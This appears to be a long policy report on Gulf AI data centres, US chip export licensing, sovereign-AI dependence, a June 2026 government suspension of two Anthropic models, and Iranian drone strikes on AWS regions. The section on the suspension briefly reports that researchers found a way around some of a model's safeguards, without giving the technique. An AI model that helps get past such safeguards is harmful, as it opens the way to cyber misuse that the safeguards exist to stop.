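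Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* describes a Humain cluster of AMD chips that is already serving customers, and plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027. Humain and DataVolt had begun building a data centre at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, by 1 September, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said all the company's data centres are sold out, including those under construction. That is a good sign of demand, but customers can sign up for capacity long before chips arrive.

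### Who got the better bargain?

The $1.4 trillion pledge, which looks like by far the largest concession, probably cost the UAE much less than that. It averages $140 billion a year over ten years, roughly a quarter of the country's annual GDP. The UAE could hardly find that much new money, so the total presumably includes investments that its funds would have made anyway. The funds also own what they buy and expect a profit, so the real cost is whatever they lose by choosing an American investment over a better one elsewhere. Even so, if choosing investments for political reasons lowered the return on the full $1.4 trillion by a tenth of a percentage point, the UAE would lose $1.4 billion a year, about the price of 35,000 chips.

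Emirati officials have not hidden the connection. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the November permission and then listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman similarly raised his investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion at the White House the day before Humain got its chips.

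The two countries differed more over China. G42 had started removing Huawei equipment two years before the November permissions, while Saudi Aramco and other Saudi companies were openly using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. Commerce still approved the same number of chips for G42 and Humain. A full break with China was evidently not necessary for a first licence, at least for a company whose own data centres met American conditions. It may have mattered more in July, when BIS was deciding whom to trust with unlimited purchases, but the UAE's help in the war and the monitoring system may have mattered too. Two countries are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

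When Democrats at the February hearing pointed out that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, Helberg replied that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee disagree and count at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the purchase. If Helberg is right, the UAE might have received chips without making concessions. But in October 2025 Washington approved chips for American companies in the UAE and not for G42, which suggests that it was still bargaining over who would own them.

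The United States gave up rather little. Nvidia sells the chips at a profit, American companies get most of the computing on the campus, and BIS can change the rule at any time. The main drawbacks are the security risk of having so many advanced chips abroad and the possibility that American buyers will wait longer for theirs.

Congress could also make the terms stricter. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that a change of leadership at Nvidia in November gave lawmakers a new chance to push several chip-control bills. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the Gulf's chip deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive the leadership change. Relying on those agreements protects G42 and Humain from trouble at a supplier but leaves them more exposed to policy changes in Washington.

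The timing of the exchange also favours the United States. The UAE has already removed the Huawei equipment, supported the war and put up the first buildings, and it cannot undo any of this if BIS refuses the next chips. Its best remaining leverage is the investment pledge, because most of that money is due over the next several years and Abu Dhabi could slow it down.

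## Does owning data centres reduce dependence on foreign providers?

Owning data centres makes a state less dependent on foreign providers only if it can also operate them and has a model to run on them. Such a state could keep most of its AI services running for a year or two after foreign suppliers cut it off. A state that owns the building but leaves the chips, the operation and the models to American companies could lose all three within days.

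### Who could cut a state off, and how fast?

The table lists the layers of a data centre from the ground up. The times are rough estimates, and each row assumes that only that layer fails.

| Layer | Who could cut the state off | How fast | What works after a month | What works after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | A foreign supplier of gas or electricity | Hours to weeks | Most of the site, if the country has other power stations | Everything, on new supplies |
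| Building | Makers of cooling and electrical parts | Months, as parts wear out | Everything | Nearly everything, with parts from elsewhere |
| Owner | The owner's home government, if the owner is foreign | Days | Nothing, unless the state takes over the site | Ageing chips, if it does |
| Operator | The operator or its home government | Minutes to days | Little, unless the state has its own engineers | Most of the site, under new engineers |
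| Chips | The US government, by refusing licences | At the next order | Every chip already installed | About four-fifths of them |
| Software and repairs | The chip's designer or the US government | Days | Nearly everything | Most of it, with fewer spares and more security holes |
| Models | The developer or its home government | Minutes to hours | Stored open-weight models | The same models, plus any newer ones still on offer |

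A state-owned data centre can still be subject to foreign law through its suppliers. American export rules apply to American-designed chips abroad, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. American law therefore covers much of what happens inside a French-owned data centre that uses Nvidia chips and is run by Microsoft. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one in which the partner country decides how to configure and govern its AI systems, while the underlying chips, leading models and cloud services remain under American control.

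Gulf and European states depend on foreign suppliers in different ways. France can buy AI chips without a licence but relies heavily on foreign cloud companies, so its main weakness is that these companies can cut off service quickly and without a government order. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. Saudi Arabia owns more of its equipment through Humain but needs American permission for each large order of chips. The UAE has easier access to chips for now, but if G42 becomes an American company to keep that access, the owner of the Abu Dhabi campus will also come under American law.

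Gulf states depend less on foreign suppliers for electricity than for any other part of AI computing, but they aren't fully independent. The UAE buys some of its gas from Qatar through a pipeline, though Qatar kept supplying it even while the UAE was boycotting Qatar between 2017 and 2021.

A state that loses access to new chips is harmed gradually. If 10 per cent of its GPUs fail each year and it cannot replace them, 81 per cent still work after two years. But if the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the state's share of it falls to 13 per cent of what it was, mostly because everyone else has kept buying. For a fixed task such as summarising medical notes, if the computing needed halves every eight months, the surviving chips can do about 6.5 times as much after two years as the whole fleet could at the start. That gain comes from newer models, so the state gets it only if somebody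 keeps publishing them.

Software creates less dependence than chips do. Nvidia sells a package of tools for building and running AI models at a list price that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, according to Yew and colleagues. At that price, the health service in the earlier example would pay about $6.5 million a year to license the tools for its 1,440 GPUs. The chips would keep working if the licence ran out, and free tools exist, but engineers who know only Nvidia's tools would need time to switch.

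### What do the measurements show?

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, provides the broadest count of foreign involvement. The index, which leaves out the United States and China, lists government-backed projects meant to reduce foreign dependence. About 70 per cent of the projects in the first edition, released in April, had at least one foreign partner, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

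A later update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, covers more than 170 infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. The drop from 70 per cent could mean that dependence is falling, or just that CNAS added different projects.

The index probably understates dependence, because a project that names only local partners may still run on Nvidia chips. It also gives every project equal weight, whether it is a small language model or a 5-gigawatt campus. Disclosed investment is far more concentrated than the projects are, with the ten largest spenders accounting for roughly 90 per cent of it and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

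Most countries also start from a foreign model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an analysis of the CNAS data, finds that 40 of 50 model projects disclose how they were built. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both. The 23 projects that adapted a model named 36 base models, some more than once. The American company Meta's Llama appears 14 times, the French company Mistral's models seven, Google's Gemma six and Alibaba's Qwen five. According to CNAS (2026), three-fifths of the foreign base models were American by August.

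Relying on Llama creates less dependence than it appears to, because Meta cannot take back copies that have already been downloaded. Meta can stop releasing new versions, which would leave projects built on Llama to improve an ageing model themselves or switch to another model family.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions about who controls computing: whose territory it is on, which country's company provides it, and which country's company supplies the chips. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is on UAE territory, with an American provider and American chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol is on British territory, with a British provider and mostly American chips. A new state-funded data centre in China is Chinese on all three counts. By this test, Britain has more control over Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips than the UAE will have over the 500,000 planned for Stargate UAE, though Britain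 has far less computing power.

### The model cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

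The Commerce Department's letter, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, required a licence for any foreign user to access the two new models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, though its older models stayed available. Customers who used the new models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to the developer and the platforms could not prevent the shutdown.

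*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow flaw that exposed minor vulnerabilities. It later tested eight other models, most of them weaker, and all eight could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat.

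The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it also covered Canadians and French people. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order broke with BIS's long-standing position that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is hard to call remote use a release of the technology, because a user who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters.

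None of this helped customers much. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the shutdown, and the controls ended a week later. A supplier has to obey such an order at once, but a court takes weeks or months to decide whether it is lawful.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after it became unavailable. Anthropic was then still arranging with the government to restore access for Mythos's international partners.

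Anthropic also made concessions in the settlement. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to powerful new models.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since American users lost the models too. But a hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting how long a future order would last. An order that follows from a security flaw can end when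 the developer fixes the flaw, while one meant to extract concessions could last until the other government gives in.

### Would owning the chips have helped?

Chips alone would not have kept Fable running, because Anthropic does not give customers the model's parameters to run on their own machines. Hosting the service in Abu Dhabi would not have helped either, because the letter restricted who could use the model, regardless of where it ran. A host government could try to seize machines holding an American model, but the developer would presumably have encrypted it, and Washington would be very unlikely to approve more chips afterwards.

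An open-weight model would have replaced part of what customers lost, because it was good enough for routine software checks. Anthropic's tests showed that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model already available in June, could find the same vulnerabilities from the Amazon report as Fable.

It was not good enough for harder work, and neither was its successor, Kimi K3, in July. British and American government testers gave K3 a simulated company network with 32 steps between entry and full control. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

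Owning chips helps a state keep access to a model it has stored. A state that runs Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on chips rented from an American cloud company could lose the service if Washington banned the hosting of Chinese models, but it could keep running the model on its own chips. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends using at least 64 AI chips, which is within the capacity of one 72-GPU rack. Such a rack costs $2.2 million to $3.6 million.

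CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. That is true of a copy that a foreign government already holds on its own machines. The Harvard Law Review notes that American export rules also exempt software that its makers have distributed widely. But China could restrict future models just as the United States did, and Singh and Sengupta point out that a model needs continual updates and monitoring after release. A government that lets foreign companies do this work gradually becomes dependent on them again.

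### Are companies selling sovereignty on the terms of an oil concession?

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell products or services that they call "sovereign". Yew and colleagues argue that this lets suppliers decide what the word means. They start from four senses that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished, which fit the Abu Dhabi campus unevenly:

- **Interdependence sovereignty** is control over what crosses the border. Storing Emirati data at home gives the UAE more of it, though an American operator may still have to hand data over.
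- **Domestic sovereignty** is effective control inside the country. The UAE controls the land and power, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt.
- **Westphalian sovereignty** is the exclusion of outside authorities. The campus reduces it, because American officials can monitor how G42 uses its clusters.
- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states. The UAE has gained a good deal of this, including a presidential unveiling and a place on a short list of trusted buyers.

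A government can truthfully announce that a project strengthens its sovereignty in one sense while it loses sovereignty in another.

The comparison with oil concerns the first half of the twentieth century, when American and British companies signed agreements for exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, called its work in Saudi Arabia a "partnership" and hired historians to tell a story of national progress through technology. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which turned political disputes into technical ones and kept the question of who should control the oil out of discussion. When new contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries greater formal authority, many still could not check what the companies were doing.

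Training was similarly limited, because oil companies taught local workers to operate their equipment but did most of the engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's courses, which have trained over 100,000 developers in India. Developers who learn Nvidia's tools gain a useful skill, but their employers then have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with oil companies is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host country already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply something it lacks. Oil can also be extracted only where there are deposits, while AI companies present their product as something any country can "grow".

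That difference weakens the host's bargaining position, in one respect, compared with oil. Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of Aramco by 1980 and still had decades of oil in the ground. If Abu Dhabi took over a data centre, it would get chips that lose most of their value in about five years, and no American company would sell it replacements. On the other hand, the Gulf states of 2026 are rich, have experienced lawyers and chose these deals over other investments. Their chip contracts also come up for renegotiation every few years, whereas an oil concession could bind a poor government for generations.

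The most useful proposal in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* is to measure how much know-how the host country gains. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on the training, research and salaries they provide in the kingdom. For Humain, a good test would be whether Saudi engineers could adapt a model and keep it running for a month without the vendor's help.

### Which hedges work?

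Owning shares in a laboratory did not protect foreign investors' access to its models in June. MGX holds a stake in Anthropic, but the order restricting Mythos made no exception for shareholders' countries, and the first outside users to regain access were American organisations. An investor might sell its shares to pay for a replacement if their price rises, but a government ban on a laboratory's best product is more likely to push the price down.

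Buying chips from several suppliers protects a state against trouble at one company. Gulf states that rely on Nvidia, for example, could be affected if its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left, because he has promoted sovereign AI in person and has his own relationships with Gulf leaders.

Huang's departure did not shut down any installed GPUs. The risk is to future orders, and it comes mostly from Washington, where lawmakers used the affair to push for tighter controls on chips. Buying from AMD, Cerebras or Qualcomm would not reduce that risk, because they are also American, but a second supplier is still worth having for better prices and faster deliveries. Humain already plans to use several suppliers. At 500 GPUs per megawatt, its 600,000 Nvidia GPUs would need about 1,200 megawatts, roughly the same as its planned AMD and Qualcomm chips combined.

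Among these options, only Chinese chips are beyond Washington's direct power to withhold, but a state that buys them in quantity could lose access to American chips, the outcome it was trying to guard against. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere might break American export rules. Chinese manufacturers also have a large home market to supply first. A small cluster of Chinese chips for government work might be worth the diplomatic trouble to a state that expects to lose American chips anyway. For the UAE, whose 5-gigawatt campus depends on American approval, buying Chinese chips looks like a bad trade.

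Open-weight models are the cheapest way to reduce the risk of depending on foreign providers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that secure domestic machines for government work cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keeping a stored open-weight model, and practising switching between them. Similarly, in a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

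States could use treaties to secure access to AI models they cannot build themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that some governments are already seeking legal guarantees of access to foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski would like these to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. A promise of advance notice would be the least reliable of these terms, because a government that believes it has found a cyber weapon will not wait 30 days before restricting access. An exemption for named hospitals and cyber security agencies is more realistic, because the US Commerce Department created a similar one for American organisations in two weeks.

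Cutting off foreign customers would also hurt American companies. Anthropic and its competitors earn money from these customers, and a refusal of chips for Stargate UAE would hurt OpenAI and Oracle as well as G42. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that unreliable access could drive countries towards Chinese AI. These risks did not prevent the June order, though they probably helped to end it quickly. Renting a data centre to American companies therefore makes a cut-off less likely, but it leaves the host with less computing power if one happens.

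The table compares four forms of ownership against the main threats.

| Threat | Renting from an American cloud company | Owning the building, with an American company's chips and staff | Owning the chips, with local staff and stored open models | Owning shares in a foreign laboratory or data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws its model | Lost at once; other models may remain | Lost at once; other models may remain | Open models keep running | No protection |
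| Washington refuses new chips | Little effect, since the cloud company can use other countries' sites | Growth stops, but the American tenant has a reason to object | Old chips keep running and fall behind | No computing at home either way |
| Washington bars American companies from serving the country | Everything lost within days | Building stands idle | Most work continues, with harder repairs | Shares keep their value unless Washington freezes them |
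| An American court demands data | Exposed | Exposed | Safe if no American company holds the data | Does not arise |
| A chip supplier gets into trouble | The cloud company's problem | The tenant's problem | Late orders and repairs | Possible loss on the shares |
| Undersea cables fail | Slow or lost | Local services can continue | Local services continue | No help |
| An attack or power failure hits the site | Safe if the machines are abroad | Lost | Lost without a second site | Safe, but the state has no right to the computing |

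## What happened when Gulf data centres were attacked?

Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026, and another drone damaged a third site in Bahrain soon afterwards. Bahrain came under attack again in the spring and in July. By September Amazon had given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE service. Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus, but there is no confirmed strike on it.

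### What did Iran hit?

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a group of data centres, which it calls a "region", in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the UAE in 2022. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep a copy of their work in a second zone in case the first fails.

"Objects" hit a data centre in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire, according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, including the back-up generators, and a second zone also failed. The Stack reported that AWS attributed the trouble to drones nearly 36 hours after first reporting it. AWS then confirmed direct hits on two UAE sites and damage to a Bahrain site from a nearby strike. It is unclear whether Iran was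 aiming at the Bahrain site, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

The attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, and the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain failed again on 24 March, and the company blamed nearby drone activity. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported another attack at the start of April, but Amazon declined to comment on it. On 30 April AWS said that neither its Bahrain region nor its UAE region could reliably support customers' applications and that repairs would take months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. It also stopped billing customers in both regions.

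The July attack is harder to assess. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) points out that the region being offline did not confirm this, because it had already been offline for months. A week later Bloomberg examined European satellite images and found damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar. Its analyst said the images did not show how extensive the damage was, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. There is good evidence that Iran hit both sites, but the sharper images showing heavy damage came from the IRGC itself.

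AWS announced the permanent losses on 15 September. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using back-ups or data they could still reach. It is unclear how much of the loss in Bahrain dates from July.

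### Why did the back-ups fail?

Availability zones protect customers against accidents. Each zone has its own power and cooling, and they are far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. But they are usually within 100 kilometres of each other, so that customers can copy data between them almost instantly, and so an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach the others.

Suppose a region has three zones, and accidents give each a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a war in which each zone has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed. The chance of losing all three then rises to about one in 400, because the war threatens them all at once.

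Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). For data stored there, only copies outside the region were safe. In the UAE, customers with a second copy in another availability zone might still recover it, though perhaps only after months of repairs.

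Some customers may have had no backup abroad because data residency rules required them to keep their data in the country. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, companies under these rules can obey and risk losing their data to a missile, or back it up in London or Frankfurt and risk a fine. TeleGeography expects that governments may have to change the rules.

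States can also agree to host each other's data. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important government records on its own servers in Luxembourg, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. The UAE and France announced plans for "virtual data embassies" in 2025. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets foreign customers store data there under their own country's law. That law would not have protected their data from attack in 2026, so the host's distance from likely enemies matters as much as the treaty. A data embassy preserves records but may not provide the chips to run AI on them.

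### Why did Iran attack data centres?

Iran's IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting American forces (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It made the same accusation in July, when Iran also described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power station under construction at Darkhovin.

Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. But AWS has data centres around the world, so the military's use of AWS does not show that it used those in Bahrain or the UAE. The US military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations,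 according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Outsiders could hardly tell, since data centres holding military data are not labelled as such, as Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out.

His remark comes from *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent that puts more weight on economic pressure. Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and a data centre is another expensive target that a cheap drone can damage. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets said the attacks undermined confidence in the Gulf as a place to invest in AI. Economic pressure explains the July strike better than the military account does, since destroying equipment that had been out of service for months would do little to weaken American forces. It does not explain why Iran singled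 out Amazon, when attacking data centres owned by Gulf companies would have served the same purpose.

A third account is that Gulf states made themselves targets by siding with Washington. Responsible Statecraft describes the American chip deals as a "loyalty test" and notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on an IRGC target list. Iran's threat against Stargate UAE fits this account, but the first targets fit it much less well, because Amazon had opened both regions years before the 2025 chip deals.

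American ownership seems the best single explanation for which targets Iran hit. It made the sites useful for putting pressure on Washington, and Amazon's military contracts gave Iran a justification. Bahrain's main telecoms company, Batelco, runs the Askar site, according to ICT Business, but this local involvement did not protect it. Hosting American companies may give Washington another reason to defend the Gulf, as hoped, but it also gave Iran another reason to attack.

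### What did governments and investors do next?

The UAE kept building. In September, however, six people told Reuters that it was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries the details:

- The first gigawatt was to stay where it was, with added protection against attack from the air.
- The remaining capacity would probably be spread around the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometre campus.
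- Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.
- The redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra back-up power and cooling.

Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it was continually reviewing the details.

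In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site of the campus's first gigawatt. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's defences may help protect the campus, but being close to the base also puts it in danger.

Saudi Arabia did not visibly slow down either. Humain kept expanding its projects and started work at Oxagon, a Red Sea site much further from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, though still within range of Iranian missiles.

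Outside investors also stayed at first. A week after the March attacks, Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, but this is weak evidence because nobody knew then how long the repairs would take. In April Ma called the Gulf's AI foundation "remarkably fireproof", noting that Iran had hit only three of the region's 233 data centres. That count is misleading because damage to a few buildings put two whole cloud regions out of service. Ma was also writing five months before AWS announced the permanent losses.

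Insurers have been more cautious. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were not comfortable with certain risks and that some clients were hesitating to go ahead. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy that cover separately, if it is available.

Even a modest insurance premium would cancel out the savings from the Gulf's cheap electricity. Insuring a $44 billion data centre at 1 per cent a year would cost $440 million, compared with about $350 million saved by paying four cents less per kilowatt-hour. Lenders would probably want a higher return from an owner without insurance. Because the equipment loses value steadily, the owner has an average of about $22 billion tied up in it, so two extra percentage points on the cost of capital would also add about $440 million a year. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, had warned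 investors in March that the region faced such a "risk premium". If a state insures its own data centre, its citizens bear any loss.

It is disputed how well hardening can protect data centres. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that they are essentially giant warehouses and that little can protect them from bombs and drones. He is probably right about cruise missiles, but simpler measures could help against small drones, because much of the harm in March came after the impact, from fire, water and loss of power. If protection added 10 per cent to the $14 billion cost of everything except the computing hardware, it would cost about $150 million a year on the earlier assumptions. It would pay for itself if it lowered the insurance premium by a third of a percentage point.

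### One large campus or several smaller sites?

Spreading out the computing makes a catastrophic loss much less likely. Suppose each attack has a 30 per cent chance of disabling its target, and the attacker makes either one attack or five. If the computing is split among five smaller sites, each site receives one of the five attacks.

| | One 1-gigawatt campus | Five 200-megawatt sites |
|---|---|---|
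| Average loss from a single attack | 300 MW | 60 MW |
| Average loss from five attacks | 832 MW | 300 MW |
| Chance that five attacks disable everything | 83% | 0.2% |
| Chance that five attacks disable something | 83% | 83% |

These figures overstate the campus's vulnerability in two ways. The campus has many buildings, so one drone would disable all of it only by hitting something they share, such as the main substation. A single site is also easier to defend. If concentrating the air defences there cut each attack's chance of success from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent, the campus would lose no more on average than the five sites.

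The smaller sites also have drawbacks, because each needs a grid connection, cooling and guards, and several could fail together if they depend on the same power station or desalination plant. Dividing chips among sites makes large training runs harder but matters much less for inference. The UAE could therefore sensibly split up the capacity it wants for government services and for selling inference abroad, and leave training to a few well-defended sites or to other countries. Iran could reach any site in the UAE, so dispersing capacity within the country would protect better against a limited attack than against a long campaign.

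### Does the case for computing at home survive?

The attacks in March showed the risk to a state of keeping all its computing at home. Gulf businesses lost services because the machines were nearby, and most recovered by moving to data centres abroad. Renting all computing abroad carries a different risk, as the Anthropic cut-off showed in June, when customers lost services because a foreign government could order the supplier to stop.

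For essential services, a state can guard against both fairly cheaply. The health service in the earlier example needed 20 racks, costing $43 million to $72 million. A second set in a distant, friendly country would double the cost to at most $144 million, still far less than the cost of a gigawatt campus. The state would also need a copy of the model and the patients' records there, a law allowing this, and engineers who had practised switching to the second set.

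The attacks do more to weaken the case for exporting computing. A customer in Milan can buy the same computing from Norway, and will want either a lower price from Abu Dhabi or a promise that another site will take over if a missile hits. G42 could make that promise by renting capacity abroad, but this would reduce its profit. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mostly outside the Gulf, so it can absorb the loss of a few data centres and move its customers elsewhere. That would be much harder for a state with most of its AI investment on one campus.

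## What do these data centres mean for controls on China and for other countries' access?

American-designed chips in the Gulf weaken the controls on China only if someone ships them to China or lets Chinese companies use them remotely. The best public evidence of diversion comes from Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf, but this is only mildly reassuring because American enforcement has been so patchy. The new data centres could supply poorer countries with affordable everyday AI, though the American government would influence who gets it.

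### Does selling chips keep China out of the Gulf?

Soliman makes the fullest case for exports. He argues that Gulf data centres with American chips and cloud software would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa, and give customers there an alternative to Chinese systems, an arrangement he calls "compute-for-alignment". The Trump administration has similarly argued that blanket restrictions may push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

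The best evidence for this view is that G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips. But KSL notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the UAE. Saudi Arabia received its first large permission to buy American chips while Aramco was openly using DeepSeek. Chip sales seem to push Chinese suppliers out of the buildings that hold American chips but have little effect on them elsewhere in the country.

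Critics quoted in CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* object that the sales strengthen governments with deepening economic, military and technology ties to Russia and China. Soliman answers that refusing to sell would not stop the Gulf states, because they could take a longer and more complex route through Beijing. His argument is less convincing because Chinese manufacturers do not have plenty of chips to spare.

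Soliman also thinks the United States can benefit from Gulf computing without defending it as it once defended oil. He published this on 26 February 2026, two days before the war with Iran began. Chips and defence have since become hard to separate. By July BIS was citing the UAE's part in the American campaign as a reason to ease the chip rules, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the country as increasingly important to Washington's strategy towards Iran.

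The July rule gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern state has, including Israel (Semafor, *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, 2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). BIS cites the UAE's help in the war and its investments, but most of that came before July, so the rule looks more like a reward for past support than an exchange for new commitments. A reward can still encourage good behaviour, particularly because G42's approval expires in April 2027.

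### More capacity, or fewer chips for Americans?

Soliman expects energy, not chips, to be the real limit on AI. On that view, a chip in Abu Dhabi can be running while one in Virginia sits unused for lack of a grid connection. Senate Democrats have argued instead that the Gulf deals deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here", CEPA reports.

These claims depend on which shortage is worse. In late 2026 demand for AI chips exceeds supply and memory is scarce, which supports the Democrats' claim. But under the agreement proposed in 2025, about four-fifths of the UAE's chips would go to American companies, so many would still serve American developers from outside the United States.

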